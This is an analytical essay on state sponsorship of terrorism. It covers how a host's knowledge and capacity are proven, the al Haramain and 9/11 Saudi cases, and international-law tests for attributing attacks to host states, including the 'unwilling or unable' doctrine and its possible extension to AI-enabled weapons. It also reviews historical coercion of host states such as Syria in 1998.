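Active sponsorship often leaves physical evidence. Investigators can trace weapons, follow payments and question captured fighters about who trained them. Some sponsors make this easier, and Byman noted that leaders in Iran and Taliban Afghanistan at times boasted of their support.

A government's actions can also be evidence of its capacity to stop a group. If the police in a border district regularly catch cigarette smugglers but never the group's couriers, they could probably have caught the couriers. A government's later conduct can also show what it could have done earlier. After al-Qaeda attacked residential compounds in Riyadh in May 2003, killing 34 people, the Saudi government tightened its controls on money transfers, restricted charitable donations abroad and published the names and photographs of wanted men. It could probably have done some of this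 before, though Byman also thought the shortage of competent officials was genuine.

Knowledge is harder to prove because the files and witnesses are usually under the host's control. According to *Rogue Operators*, an article on state sponsors, governments are sometimes divided or do not control their own intelligence services, so a colonel may know something his minister does not. A government can also deliberately avoid finding out. The coercing state's evidence also often comes from spies or intercepted calls that it does not want to reveal.

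All of these problems came up over al Haramain, a large Saudi charity with branches in at least 50 countries. *Al Haramain Case Study* describes the case in a chapter of the *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph*, by Roth, Greenburg and Wille of the 9/11 Commission's staff. The commissioners did not approve the monograph's text. By 1996, American intelligence agencies were collecting information that some of the charity's branches financed terrorism. After the 1998 embassy bombings, the United States gave the Saudis evidence that al Haramain employees in East Africa may have helped plan them. It also asked for information about the charity's staff around the world and got no substantive answer.

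The staff were not sure that this silence reflected guilty knowledge, though it looks that way. They found that Washington had asked the Saudis for little and given them too little information to act on, partly because it cared more about oil, Iraq and the Middle East peace process. Senior American officials did not want to confront the Saudis with mere suspicions. A National Security Council official said that one corrupt employee would hardly justify closing a charity.

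In March 2002, the United States and Saudi Arabia jointly froze the assets of al Haramain's offices in Bosnia and Somalia. Within months, American officials heard that both offices had reopened or were still active, and the Saudis said they had not known. The crown prince said he would act on any specific information the Americans provided. Some American officials took this for lip service, since the charity had its headquarters in Riyadh. Others doubted the Saudis could find out much on their own. The staff raised a third possibility, that the Saudis feigned ignorance because they thought, correctly in many cases, that the Americans were withholding intelligence.

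In January 2003, American officials finally gave the Saudis a detailed paper on al Haramain's branches, people and methods of moving money. After that, the Saudis could not plausibly claim ignorance of what it contained. A formal notice like this is probably the best available way to establish what a state knew, because it fixes a date by which the state had the information. But the accuser has to reveal some of what it knows, and the notice doesn't show what the state knew in earlier years.

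American courts have been just as slow to settle the question. Relatives of people killed on September 11 sued Saudi Arabia in 2003, alleging that its employees had knowingly helped the hijackers. In August 2025, federal judge George Daniels refused to dismiss the case. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *District Court Denies Saudi Arabia's Motion to Dismiss 9/11 Claims*, he relied heavily on inference. Omar al Bayoumi, officially an accountant and data technician, helped two hijackers find an apartment in San Diego and co-signed their lease. He called the Saudi embassy and consulate around that time, and his pay doubled after a trip home. Investigators later recovered from him a sketch of an airplane with calculations about its flight path.

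Daniels decided only that his court could hear the case, so the families would still have to prove their claims at trial. Saudi Arabia denies any involvement. Appeals judges heard its challenge to the ruling on October 7, 2026, and KSAT's *Federal appeals judges don't reveal how they'll rule on Saudi Arabia's effort* (2026) reported that the judges did not say when they would decide. If the families win, Saudi Arabia's grade will move from tolerated fundraising toward active help.

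### One penalty for most grades

The 2001 doctrine did not make these distinctions. Bush's phrase "harbor or support" plainly covered arming a group and giving it safe haven, and it covered tolerating fundraising if "support" included private donations. It made no exception for governments too weak to act. The later addition of "knowingly" exempted hosts that were unaware of the group, but it did not distinguish degrees of responsibility among the rest.

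Even with that word, a broad reading could have covered the United States. Staff of the 9/11 Commission described how the FBI had watched groups in the country that appeared to raise money for foreign jihadists. Many of the groups seemed to have some connection to al-Qaeda or bin Laden. Agents kept gathering intelligence on them with little hope of bringing a criminal case.

Treating the grades alike affects what hosts choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a host gains 10 from arming a group, because the group weakens a rival, and 6 from only tolerating it, because that pleases the group's admirers at home. If the host cracks down, it loses 3 from riots and reprisals. The last three columns give the host's result after the coercing state's penalty.

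| Host's choice | No penalty | One penalty of 8 | One penalty of 14 | Graded: 14 for arming, 6 for tolerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm the group | 10 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| Tolerate it | 6 | −2 | −8 | 0 |
| Crack down | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

If arming and tolerating the group carry the same penalty, the host does best by arming the group when the penalty is 8 and by cracking down when it is 14. It never chooses toleration, because arming always leaves it 4 better off than tolerating. Under the graded penalties, the host tolerates the group instead of arming it, so the group would keep its donors but lose the state's weapons.

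So a single penalty can work, and even work better than graded ones, if it is large enough (above 13 in this example) and the host believes it will be imposed. But a coercing state cannot credibly threaten every host with a penalty that large. Byman thought military force against many passive sponsors was inconceivable because they were allies on other matters, as Saudi Arabia was. A host that cannot crack down is worse off still, because it is punished whatever it does.

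According to Byman, Sudan had stopped working closely with radical groups against Western targets, but the United States still classed it as a state sponsor because several such groups remained there. Sudan got little credit for reducing its support. Byman also warned that passive sponsors might become active ones under pressure. Their leaders often fear their own public more than a foreign government, so they may embrace the radicals to survive.

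There is still a good case for the single penalty. A host can understand it without studying Byman's categories, and it removes the reward for disguising support. Under the graded scheme, a government that secretly sends its weapons through a private charity cuts its penalty from 14 to 6. The case of Al Haramain shows how hard this could be to detect. Al Haramain and the Saudi government both called the charity private, yet two government ministers had supervisory roles over it and the state had given it money.

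If the coercing state had to prove its case, the expected penalty would again depend on what the host did, even if the official penalty were the same for all. Suppose the coercing state can prove arming nine times in ten but toleration only three times in ten. With a single penalty of 14, the host's expected penalty is 12.6 for arming and 4.2 for tolerating. Toleration then gives the host its best result, a net gain of 1.8, and a strong reason to keep its officials ignorant. Bush did not promise to prove anything, so hosts could not count on a lack of evidence to protect them. But without a proof requirement, arming and tolerating again carry the same expected penalty, and a government that honestly did not know has no defense.

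Defenders could also point to the harm that toleration can do. Byman himself judged that inaction by countries such as Germany, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia had mattered at least as much to the September 11 plot as al-Qaeda's haven in Afghanistan. He wanted toleration to be punished more heavily but kept separate from active sponsorship. He proposed a presumption that governments should do all they can against terrorists, and a formal category for passive sponsors with its own penalties. These would begin with embarrassment and travel bans and rise to economic sanctions if nothing changed. The coercing state would have to specify the conduct it was punishing and lift the penalties when that conduct stopped.

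The IRA case supports Byman. Britain lobbied Washington and appealed directly to Irish-Americans without threatening force, and by the mid-1980s the IRA's large-scale arms buying in the United States had collapsed, though the group then turned to Libya. The Saudi case supports him less, because the royal family, embarrassed after September 11, scrambled to look cooperative but cracked down seriously only after al-Qaeda had attacked inside the kingdom. Byman also drew on cases in which toleration had declined, so they cannot show how often this kind of pressure fails.

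## Whether harboring a group makes its attack the state's own in law

Byman graded hosts by how much they had done, but under the law of attribution a group's attack either is the state's own act or is not. This distinction matters most when the victim wants to use force. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with exceptions for consent, for authorization by the Security Council and, under Article 51, for self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." In October 2001 the Taliban had not consented, and the Council had not expressly authorized a war. If al-Qaeda's attack counted as Afghanistan's, the United States could defend itself against Afghanistan as it would against any state that attacked it. Otherwise it needed another legal basis for bombing Taliban troops.

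### Who controlled the operation

The strictest test comes from the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). In the early 1980s the United States armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. Nicaragua sued and asked the Court to treat the contras' killings and kidnappings as American acts. The United States withdrew after losing an argument over jurisdiction, so the Court decided the case without it.

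Jinks (2003), *State Responsibility for the Acts of Private Armed Groups*, a critique of the harboring doctrine, quotes the central passage of the Nicaragua judgment. Even "preponderant or decisive" American participation in financing, training and equipping the contras, selecting their targets and planning their whole operation did not make the United States responsible for their violations. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras broke the law, and it could not. The judges did hold the United States responsible for attacks on Nicaraguan ports and oil installations, because it paid the men who carried them out and they acted on its instructions.

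The United States still lost. By arming and training the contras it had breached its own duty not to intervene in Nicaragua.

The judgment also dealt with self-defense, because the United States said it was protecting El Salvador, whose rebels were getting weapons through Nicaragua. The Court held that a state commits an armed attack if it sends armed bands over a border to do what a regular army would do, or is substantially involved in sending them. Supplying rebels with weapons or logistical support may break other rules, but it is not an armed attack. Sir Robert Jennings, the British judge, dissented because he thought supplying weapons could amount to an armed attack when combined with other kinds of involvement. The majority's view was still the Court's position on September 11, 2001, and it was a serious obstacle to treating a host as an attacker.

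In 1999 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia relaxed the test for control in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of atrocities. Some of the charges applied only in a war between states, so the judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf. The appeals chamber thought that the effective control test contradicted the logic of state responsibility and did not match the past practice of states and courts. For an organized military group it required only "overall control." The state had to help plan the group's military activity in general, besides paying or equipping it, but did not have to order each operation. For individuals and unorganized groups, the chamber still required specific instructions from the state.

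The Taliban's relationship with al-Qaeda meets neither test. As Jinks noted, the United States did not try to show that al-Qaeda acted on the Taliban's behalf. Overall control would have required the Taliban to help run al-Qaeda's campaign against the United States, though this test may look easier to meet because al-Qaeda was organized and had camps. Bin Laden also funded the Taliban, rather than the reverse. Some commentators argued that the two were effectively partners and that this was enough, but partners can each pursue their own plans, as al-Qaeda did.

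### Instructions, adoption and assistance

The International Law Commission finished its articles on state responsibility in August 2001, weeks before the September 11 attacks. Three of the articles are relevant to a state that harbors an armed group.

Article 8 is the general rule on instructions, direction and control. It requires control over the wrongful conduct itself, so its wording is closer to Nicaragua than to Tadić. The case against the Taliban also fails under this rule.

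Article 11 makes an exception for a private act that a state later acknowledges and adopts. It draws on the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by students in November 1979. The International Court of Justice did not treat the initial assault as Iran's act, but it held that Iran itself was detaining the hostages once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved the occupation and decided to keep them. Burke-White and Slaughter (2002) claimed in a footnote to *An International Constitutional Moment* that the Taliban had endorsed the September 11 attacks in the same way.

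That is hard to accept. Taliban officials denied that bin Laden was involved in the attacks, so they were not claiming the attacks as their own. The Commission's commentary also says that verbal approval is generally not enough. Khomeini went beyond approval by using the hostages to press Iran's demands for more than a year. The hijackings were over in a morning, which left no ongoing act for the Taliban to take over.

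Under Article 16, a state that knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act is itself responsible. Al-Qaeda was not a state, so the article did not apply. Jinks asked why knowingly helping should be enough for responsibility when the recipient is a government but not when it is a private group. He suggested that a government's acts are already public acts, whereas a private killing becomes a matter between states only if something ties it to a state.

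If Article 16 were extended to private groups, it would still require the Taliban to have known the circumstances of the wrongful act. They gave bin Laden territory and protection, and after the embassy bombings they knew what he used them for, but there is no evidence that they knew of the 9/11 plot. A prosecutor might answer that a government knows enough once it has seen a group it shelters attack the same country twice. This is probably the best argument available under the articles, but it depends on extending Article 16 to private groups, which the Commission did not do.

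### Whether September 2001 lowered the threshold

The October 7 letter did not claim that the United States had met any of these tests, yet most governments accepted the war. When the United States invoked Article 51 for its missile strikes after the 1998 embassy bombings, the Security Council did not recognize a right of self-defense. In September 2001 the Council recognized that right in two resolutions, and in November it condemned the Taliban for letting al-Qaeda use Afghanistan as a base. NATO invoked the clause that treats an attack on one ally as an attack on all, after finding that al-Qaeda had carried out the attacks and that the Taliban were protecting its leaders. The Organization of American States invoked a similar treaty. Jinks concluded from these reactions that the threshold for attributing an attack to a state had probably dropped from controlling the group to harboring or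 supporting it. Some lawyers spoke of "instant custom," since customary law normally takes years of practice to form.

This evidence had weak points, some of which Jinks pointed out himself. The Council had written "armed attack" when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, but in 2001 it wrote "terrorist attack," perhaps because its members did not know how to classify what had happened. It also blamed no state in its September resolutions. Governments that sympathized with the United States after three thousand deaths may not have meant to endorse a rule for every future host.

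Burke-White and Slaughter welcomed a change, writing that effective control "seems insufficient" against global criminals and the states that harbor them, but they did not propose to abandon it. They asked whether the government was still distinguishable from the terrorists. If it was, effective control could still apply, and the victim might have to respond without force. If the leaders of both were jointly directing the state's money, policy and police, an attack on the government would be lawful, either as an attack on the terrorists or as a response to an act of state. They cited Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, who had said al-Qaeda members had in effect taken over Afghanistan.

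Their version is much narrower than Bush's. It might cover the Taliban, depending on how far its leadership had merged with al-Qaeda's, but not Saudi Arabia, whose government and al-Qaeda were enemies. It would also tend to exempt a host that gave a group everything it asked for but kept its distance from it.

Jinks thought the change was real and a mistake. He distinguished primary rules, which tell states what to do, from secondary rules, which settle whose acts count as a state's. A new primary rule against sheltering terrorists would affect only that subject, while a looser rule of attribution would apply across international law. Under the looser rule, the United States would have been responsible for the contras' war crimes, a finding it had avoided in 1986. It could also have had to answer for atrocities by the Northern Alliance, which it was supplying in Afghanistan. Al-Qaeda's acts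 would arguably have become those of Yemen, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Sudan and the Philippines, several of which Washington needed as partners.

He also warned that terrorists might benefit. If al-Qaeda were an arm of the Afghan state, its captured members would have a better claim to be prisoners of war, whom a captor may not prosecute for lawful acts of combat. The group might also claim a state's immunity from civil lawsuits in American courts. These dangers seem more remote, because Jinks himself said that many fighters would fail the other conditions for prisoner-of-war status, and a judge could refuse immunity to a group that no government had ever called its agent. The point about American clients is harder to answer, because the United States regularly supports armed groups it does not control.

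Jinks wanted states to spell out the duty not to support or tolerate terrorists, and the consequences of breaching it, but admitted that they would first have to agree on what terrorism is. Trapp (2011), in *State responsibility for international terrorism*, worked from duties that states already have, including to prevent terrorist acts, to extradite or prosecute suspects and to take no part in terrorism. For Trapp, the rules of responsibility apply to a state that fails to prevent or punish terrorism as well as to one that takes part. On that basis, the Taliban were already in breach when they refused to surrender bin Laden as the Security Council demanded, even if the hijackings are not attributed to them.

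Such a breach entitles the victim to demand that the host stop and make reparation, and to retaliate by peaceful means. It does not by itself permit war, so some lawyers looked for a position in between. In a 2005 article on attacks by private actors, Tom Ruys and Sten Verhoeven accepted that self-defense requires some involvement by the host, but held that the host need not control the attackers. Ruth Wedgwood had made a similar argument about the 1998 missile strikes. She wrote that a host cannot expect its territory to stay immune if it could shut down a staging area and refuses requests to do so.

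Others did not require the host to be involved at all. Article 51 does not say who has to commit the armed attack. Raphaël van Steenberghe reviewed state practice since 2001 in *Self-Defence in Response to Attacks by Non-state Actors* (2010) and found a tendency to allow self-defense against attacks that only private groups had committed. If he is right, the reaction to September 11 did not lower the threshold for attribution, because the United States could strike back at al-Qaeda without attributing the attack to a state. That justifies hitting the camps, but anyone who relies on it to justify overthrowing the Taliban has to show that removing them was necessary to stop al-Qaeda.

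### What the judges did next

The International Court of Justice had three chances to loosen its position over the next few years. In July 2004 it advised the General Assembly on the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank, which Israel had defended by citing the two resolutions of September 2001. The judges answered in one short paragraph that Article 51 recognizes self-defense when one state attacks another, and that Israel did not blame a foreign state for the attacks against it. They added that the attacks came from territory Israel controlled, which made the case different from 2001. That second reason alone might have been enough to reject Israel's argument. Rosalyn Higgins, who voted with the majority on most points, objected that the text of Article 51 does not limit self-defense to attacks by states.

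The second case was between Congo and Uganda. Ugandan rebels had raided their own country from eastern Congo, and Uganda sent its army in, taking towns and airports hundreds of kilometres from the border. In December 2005 the judges rejected Uganda's claim of self-defense. They found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved in the raids, so they did not attribute the raids to Congo. They declined to decide whether a state may ever defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces alone. Two judges, Pieter Kooijmans and Bruno Simma, thought the court should have said yes, at least where the host's government has lost control of the area.

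Uganda also complained that Congo, then called Zaire, had tolerated the rebels. The judges accepted that states have a duty not to tolerate such groups but found no breach before the war, because the rebels lived in remote mountains and neither government had managed to stop them. Byman likewise left weak states off his scale because they are unable to stop such groups.

In February 2007 the International Court of Justice decided Bosnia's case against Serbia over the 1995 massacre at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than seven thousand Muslim men and boys. Serbia had paid and supplied these forces, but the Court did not find that it had given instructions for the massacre or had effective control over it. The Court explicitly rejected the overall control test. It said the test might be suitable for deciding whether a war was international, but that as a rule of responsibility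 it stretched the link between a state and a crime almost to breaking point.

The judges then asked whether Serbia was an accomplice, since the Genocide Convention prohibits complicity and they saw little difference between that and the help described in Article 16. By 11 votes to 4, they found no conclusive proof that Serbia's leaders knew a genocide was about to happen when they gave their aid. But by 12 votes to 3, they held that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent genocide. That duty begins when a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, and it grows with the state's influence over the people involved. Serbia paid no damages because nobody could show that its efforts would have averted the killing. The judges said they were interpreting one treaty, not setting a general duty of prevention.

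These rulings largely undermine the claim that harboring a group is enough to attribute its attacks to the state. They are weaker evidence about 2001, because none involved a government that openly protected a group after it had killed thousands of people abroad. No international court has ruled on the war in Afghanistan.

### Unwilling or unable

Governments that attack groups abroad now argue that the host is unwilling or unable to stop the group, and rarely need to say that the host committed the group's crimes. Terranova traces the history of this argument in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, a 2023 student article in a Georgetown law journal that draws on a 2012 article by the law professor Ashley Deeks. Deeks traced the argument to the law of neutrality, which requires a neutral country to keep armies at war from using its land as a base. If it will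 not or cannot keep an army out, the opposing side may go in after that army. This law applies to wars between states, so it is only an analogy for private groups.

States had long used the argument against private groups. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States to destroy the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Lord Ashburton, defending the raid five years later, complained that an American militia regiment had looked on while people fired from American soil. In 1996 Turkey told the United Nations that it could not stand idle until Iraq regained control of its northern provinces, from which a terrorist organization was attacking Turkey.

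A state relying on this argument has to show that the group attacked it or is about to, that the host will not or cannot deal with the group, and that force is necessary and proportionate. It does not have to prove that the host did anything wrong. The Taliban easily meet the "unwilling" half of the test. But the argument is usually understood to allow force only against the group, whereas attribution would allow force against the host itself. It therefore supports Clinton's strikes on the camps better than it supports Bush's removal of the regime. Bush's lawyers could reply that Taliban soldiers stood between the Americans and al-Qaeda.

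The test does not specify who decides whether a host is unwilling or unable, and in practice the state that wants to use force decides. Deeks proposed that the victim state should prefer the host's consent, ask the host to act and give it time, and reasonably assess the host's control of the area, its plan for dealing with the threat and its past conduct. State practice becomes customary law only when states believe the law requires it, and Deeks conceded that she had found no case in which a state clearly said it followed the test for that reason.

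The largest public test of the argument was in Syria. In September 2014 the United States began bombing the Islamic State, which had seized parts of Syria and Iraq, and told the United Nations that the Syrian government "cannot and will not confront these safe havens effectively itself." The United States was also acting on behalf of Iraq, which faced attacks from those havens. Belgium avoided the phrase and said that Syria did not exercise effective control over the territory. Syria replied that nobody could lawfully act there without coordinating with its government. Russia condemned the American position, although President Putin had used almost the same words about Chechen rebels in Georgia in 2002.

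In October 2016 Elena Chachko and Deeks sorted governments by what they had said and done. Terranova reports their categories.

| Position | Governments |
|---|---|
| Explicit endorsement | United States, United Kingdom, Germany, Netherlands, Czech Republic, Canada, Australia, Russia, Turkey, Israel |
| Implicit endorsement | Belgium, Iran, South Africa |
| Ambiguous | France, Denmark, Norway, Portugal, the Gulf Cooperation Council's members, Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Colombia, Uganda, Rwanda, Ethiopia, India |
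| Objection | Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador, Cuba |

Supporters outnumber objectors in this count by more than three to one, but the ratio is weaker evidence of acceptance than it seems. The ten explicit supporters include Russia, which later reversed its position. Some of the ambiguous governments used force without giving a legal reason, and others gave a different one. More than 150 members of the United Nations are missing from the count, and their silence could mean acceptance, indifference or reluctance to annoy an ally. The objectors also became more vocal. In February 2021 Mexico convened an informal meeting of Security Council members and argued that Article 51 does not allow the doctrine. Its supporters have not given it up, and Israel applied similar reasoning to a rich and stable host when it struck Hamas leaders in Qatar in 2025.

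### Unable hosts and AI

The law of state responsibility excuses a host that did its best to stop an armed group, as it excused Congo. The "unwilling or unable" test, however, treats the host's inability to stop the group as a reason for another state to use force on the host's territory. Terranova expected AI to make such cases much more common, arguing that private groups would get weapons that used AI and that many governments would have no means of stopping them.

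Her evidence for the first step included an open-source study that counted 440 attacks in which private groups had used armed drones, nearly all of them between August 2016 and March 2020. She also cited a United Nations survey that asked a group of experts how likely terrorists were to use AI maliciously; 44 percent answered "very likely," 56 percent "somewhat likely" and none "unlikely." She acknowledged that there was no evidence yet of such groups using AI directly, that drones had been only partly autonomous, and that terrorists usually prefer guns and bombs. Her forecast therefore depended on AI becoming cheaper and easier to use, which was happening.

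Second, defense costs more than attack. Attackers can buy hardware and software on the open market, while radar, interceptors and hardened buildings take a great deal of money and labor. The least developed countries, some of which still struggle to provide affordable broadband, would be the last to have these defenses. If a group launched a swarm of drones from such a country, the victim could declare the host unable to stop it and send in its own forces. Under the test, the victim need not show that it would do any better against the group.

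Terranova would therefore drop "unable." A victim could use force only if the host refused both to deal with the group and to accept help. A poor state could then keep its sovereignty by accepting help, and could limit that help, for instance by taking technical aid but no foreign troops. Rich states would face the same rule. She considered restricting the change to AI and other new technologies but thought that two versions of an already vague test would cause confusion.

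Under Terranova's proposal, the host must accept help that could reasonably counter the threat, and a victim that decides the permitted help is not enough may go further without permission. This leaves a large gap. The victim still judges whether the host has done enough, so a state that wanted to intervene could offer help on terms that no government would accept. As a fallback, Terranova suggested, but did not require, that a victim show in its letter to the Security Council that it is better able than the host to defeat the group. She expected states that benefit from the test's vagueness to resist any change, and left open how the law might be amended.

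She was writing about groups that use AI as a weapon, not companies that build it. A drone swarm can plainly be an armed attack. She set aside cyberattacks, few if any of which have amounted to one. Training a dangerous model on a company's own computers would be even further from an armed attack.

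## Coercion of host states before 2001

Governments punished host states long before Bush promised to in 2001, mostly without deciding whether an attack counted as the host state's own act. They usually wanted the host to take a practical step, such as closing a camp, policing a border or making a particular man leave.

### Israel and its neighbors

Israel has the longest record of coercing host states. In the years after 1949, Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-controlled territory, and some of them attacked soldiers or civilians. Israel retaliated against the Egyptian state. Pearlman and Atzili, in *Triadic Coercion*, argue that this achieved nothing at first. King Farouk's monarchy and the army officers who overthrew it in 1952 both wanted to avoid trouble with Israel, but neither had enough police or authority in the Gaza Strip to stop the crossings.

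Pressure on a host state could also backfire. In February 1955 Israeli troops raided an army camp in Gaza and killed more than thirty Egyptian soldiers. Until then, Gamal Abdel Nasser's government had mostly tried to restrain infiltrators, but it soon began training fighters and sending them into Israel. Historians still disagree about how much the raid caused this change.

After the Suez War of 1956, the same kind of threat worked. Britain, France and Israel had attacked Egypt and then withdrawn under American and Soviet pressure, which made Nasser a hero. He pushed through sweeping reforms at home, and his regime became much stronger. He also knew he could not win another war with Israel. Egypt tightened control of its border, especially along the Gaza Strip, and the attacks from its territory stopped.

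The Baath Party seized power in Syria in 1963 after years of coups. Wendy Pearlman explains in *Triadic Coercion* (2019), written with Boaz Atzili, that rival factions inside the party competed to support Palestinian guerrillas and gave them unprecedented freedom. Israel bombed Syria and demanded that it "take responsibility" for the border, but guerrilla attacks continued because no faction could impose a decision on the others. Hafez al-Assad took over in 1970 and built a stable dictatorship, and Atzili judged that Israeli threats against it worked as intended. They worked at least on the Golan front, which Assad kept quiet after 1974 while he backed groups that fought Israel from Lebanon.

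It is harder to judge whether coercion worked in Jordan. Israel raided the country repeatedly in the 1950s and again in the late 1960s, when Palestinian guerrillas had become almost a second government there. King Hussein sent his army against them in September 1970 and had driven them out by the following summer. Israel got what it wanted, but Hussein was fighting for his throne and might have expelled the guerrillas even without the Israeli raids.

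Lebanon's government, which Syria dominated, was not free to decide whether to restrain Hezbollah. In July 1993 Israel bombarded southern Lebanon for a week and drove several hundred thousand people north, hoping that the Lebanese and Syrian governments would restrain the group. It tried again in April 1996. Both campaigns ended in understandings that limited attacks on civilians, but Hezbollah kept fighting Israeli soldiers in the occupied south until Israel withdrew in 2000.

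### What a host needs in order to comply

Pearlman and Atzili argue that weakness does not make a state easier to coerce when the coercing state wants it to act against a group it hosts, contrary to what theories of conflict between states generally assume. The host needs cohesion, meaning its leaders can agree that avoiding the next air raid matters more than whatever they gain from the group. It also needs the capacity to carry out an unpopular crackdown, which takes police, officials and standing at home. A regime without these will fail to stop the group however hard the coercing state hits it. Bombing its barracks and power stations may even reduce its capacity.

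In Pearlman and Atzili's theory, coercion can succeed only if the host state has a minimum level of strength, but a strong host can still refuse. They think strength matters more than whether the host is friendly or hostile to the coercing state. Nasser was hostile but could comply, while Lebanese governments that wanted quiet on the border could not enforce it.

Pearlman and Atzili argue that governments keep using the strategy on weak hosts, even if it fails, because of strategic culture, the shared beliefs and habits that make a course of action seem normal to a country's leaders. In their account, Israel started threatening hosts by trial and error and by the 1990s was doing it out of "conviction rather than calculation." Their clearest evidence is the 2006 war in Lebanon, for which they found no sign that commanders had worked out whether the Lebanese government could restrain Hezbollah.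 This is suggestive, though a government might also hit a weak host to warn stronger ones or because voters expect a military response.

Their evidence covers the Palestinian Authority and every state bordering Israel. According to the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments*, they looked at how each regime arose, who ran it, how its institutions worked and how it was connected to society. They found that a regime's treatment of armed groups depended mainly on its own chances of survival, whatever it said about the struggle against Israel. The best part of the design is the comparison of one country at different times, because many conditions stay the same. Egypt, for example, had the same border, enemy and leader in 1954 and 1960.

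Several things changed in Egypt at once. The regime got stronger, Nasser learned how much a war could hurt him, and United Nations peacekeepers patrolled the Egyptian side of the line from 1957 until he sent them away in 1967. Pearlman and Atzili themselves credit the war with increasing his incentive to stop the raids. It is hard to say how much of the decline in raids came from regime strength alone.

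Richard English, reviewing Pearlman and Atzili in 2019, called Israel's record a useful laboratory. But nearly all the cases in that record have the same coercing state, so the book also briefly covers India's conflict with Pakistan and Turkey's conflicts with Syria, Iraq and Iran. India tried to coerce Pakistan over Kashmiri militants in 2001 and 2008. Pearlman and Atzili think it failed because the Pakistani regime was weak. Parts of the regime, such as the intelligence services, went on helping militants whom the state had banned. Pakistan had a large army and nuclear weapons, so "weak" here has to mean divided, and outsiders cannot easily tell a divided government from a united one pretending to be divided. Pearlman and Atzili said that India needed a fuller study.

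A reviewer for South Asian Voices, a website on the region's politics, offered two more cases. In the mid-1980s, Pakistan's intelligence service helped Sikh separatists in India. India responded with covert attacks inside Pakistan, and the two countries' intelligence chiefs agreed to stop. The reviewer credited the agreement to General Zia-ul-Haq's tight control of Pakistan.

The other case was Bhutan, where the leaders of two separatist groups had settled after Indian operations pushed them out of India's northeast. Bhutan ignored them for years. In December 2003 its army attacked their camps and cleared them out, with logistical and medical help from India. It was the country's first military operation in 140 years.

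The reviewer took both cases as confirmation of the theory. Bhutan seems to me a poor fit, since India had trained its army and used diplomatic pressure, not strikes or sanctions. The reviewer doubted that Bhutan could have beaten the insurgents in the 1990s but called the regime strong by 2003, partly on the evidence that it won. Any test of the theory has to measure a regime's strength before anyone knows the result. Bhutan does show that a coercing state can help a weak host become able to comply.

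Sobelman's model is based instead on vulnerability, resilience and leverage. Applied to a host state, it implies that the host's hold over the particular group matters more than its general strength. In one of his cases, Hitler pressured two great powers, Britain and France, into coercing Czechoslovakia in 1938. The two approaches give the same answer for Lebanon in the 1990s, because Beirut was weak and had no hold over Hezbollah. They would differ for a strong government with no hold over the group, but the Israeli cases don't include a clear example.

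### Turkey and Syria, 1998

Turkey's threat to Syria in 1998 was probably the clearest success of the period. The Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) had been fighting the Turkish state since 1984, and Turkey estimated in late 1997 that more than 35,000 people had died in the conflict. The PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, lived in Damascus, though Syria denied it. President Hafez al-Assad used him as leverage against Turkey, mainly over the Euphrates, which Turkey was damming upstream.

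Syria had promised before to stop supporting the PKK, in agreements signed in 1987, 1992 and 1993. It signed the first in return for a guaranteed 500 cubic metres of river water a second. Its support seemed to decline after each agreement and then resumed, according to an analysis published soon after the crisis by the Washington Institute, an American policy center.

The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *We will carefully monitor the implementation by Syria of their commitments* (1998) comes with a list of Turkey's demands. Turkey wanted Syria to close the PKK's camps, stop supplying weapons and false papers, prosecute its members and extradite Öcalan. Unless Syria did so "immediately," Turkey reserved its right of self-defense and would demand compensation. Turkey had sent the same views through diplomatic channels in January 1996, without effect. This time its military chief accused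 Syria of waging "undeclared war," and Turkey reportedly sent 10,000 more troops to the border.

Accounts of what happened in Damascus come mostly from the papers of Abdulhalim Khaddam, then Syria's vice president, who took them to Paris in 2005 and broke with the regime. Al Majalla's *The story behind Abdullah Öcalan's high-profile exit from Syria* is based on them. Khaddam portrays himself as wise and tender-hearted, so the papers should be read with some caution. By his account, he was with Assad on October 1 when an aide brought in an envelope containing a threat of military action from the Turkish president, Süleyman Demirel. The two men concluded that Israel and the United States were behind it.

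Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, traveled between Ankara and Damascus. Demirel told him that Syria had to take some step that would let the Turkish army back down. Assad refused to issue a statement condemning the PKK, but he agreed that his foreign minister would take a question about it at a press conference in Cairo. On October 5 Khaddam and the foreign minister agreed that Öcalan had to leave Syria. Khaddam wrote that "Öcalan's cause is not ours, after all" and that it made no sense to risk a war for him.

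Khaddam told Öcalan the next evening. When Öcalan asked for help finding another country, Khaddam refused, because Syria kept denying that Öcalan was there. Öcalan left for Greece on October 8.

It is unclear whether Turkey set a fixed deadline. North Press Agency's *On the model of 1998 version, Putin proposes new Adana agreement* mentions a 48-hour ultimatum, but Khaddam's account and the Turkish list do not. The troops may have put more pressure on Syria than a deadline would have. At the meeting with Öcalan, Syria's head of political security said they did not know whether the enemy would strike "today or tomorrow."

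Turkish and Syrian officials met in the Turkish city of Adana on October 19 and 20 and signed minutes now known as the Adana agreement. Syria recognized the PKK as a terrorist organization and promised to allow it no weapons, money, camps, propaganda or transit. The two governments agreed to open a direct telephone line and to station special representatives in each other's capitals. Turkey did not get everything it wanted. Syria had not extradited Öcalan, though it stated, truthfully by then, that he was not in the country. It paid no compensation and agreed only to forward a Turkish proposal for monitoring.

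According to the Washington Institute analysis, this was unlikely to last, partly because the Syrian who signed had also signed the 1993 agreement. It lasted about twelve years. In February 1999 Turkish officials said they were satisfied, and another Washington Institute paper dates full rapprochement to within a year of Adana. Syria resumed its support for the PKK's Syrian wing only after the Syrian civil war began in 2011, when Turkey was backing the rebels.

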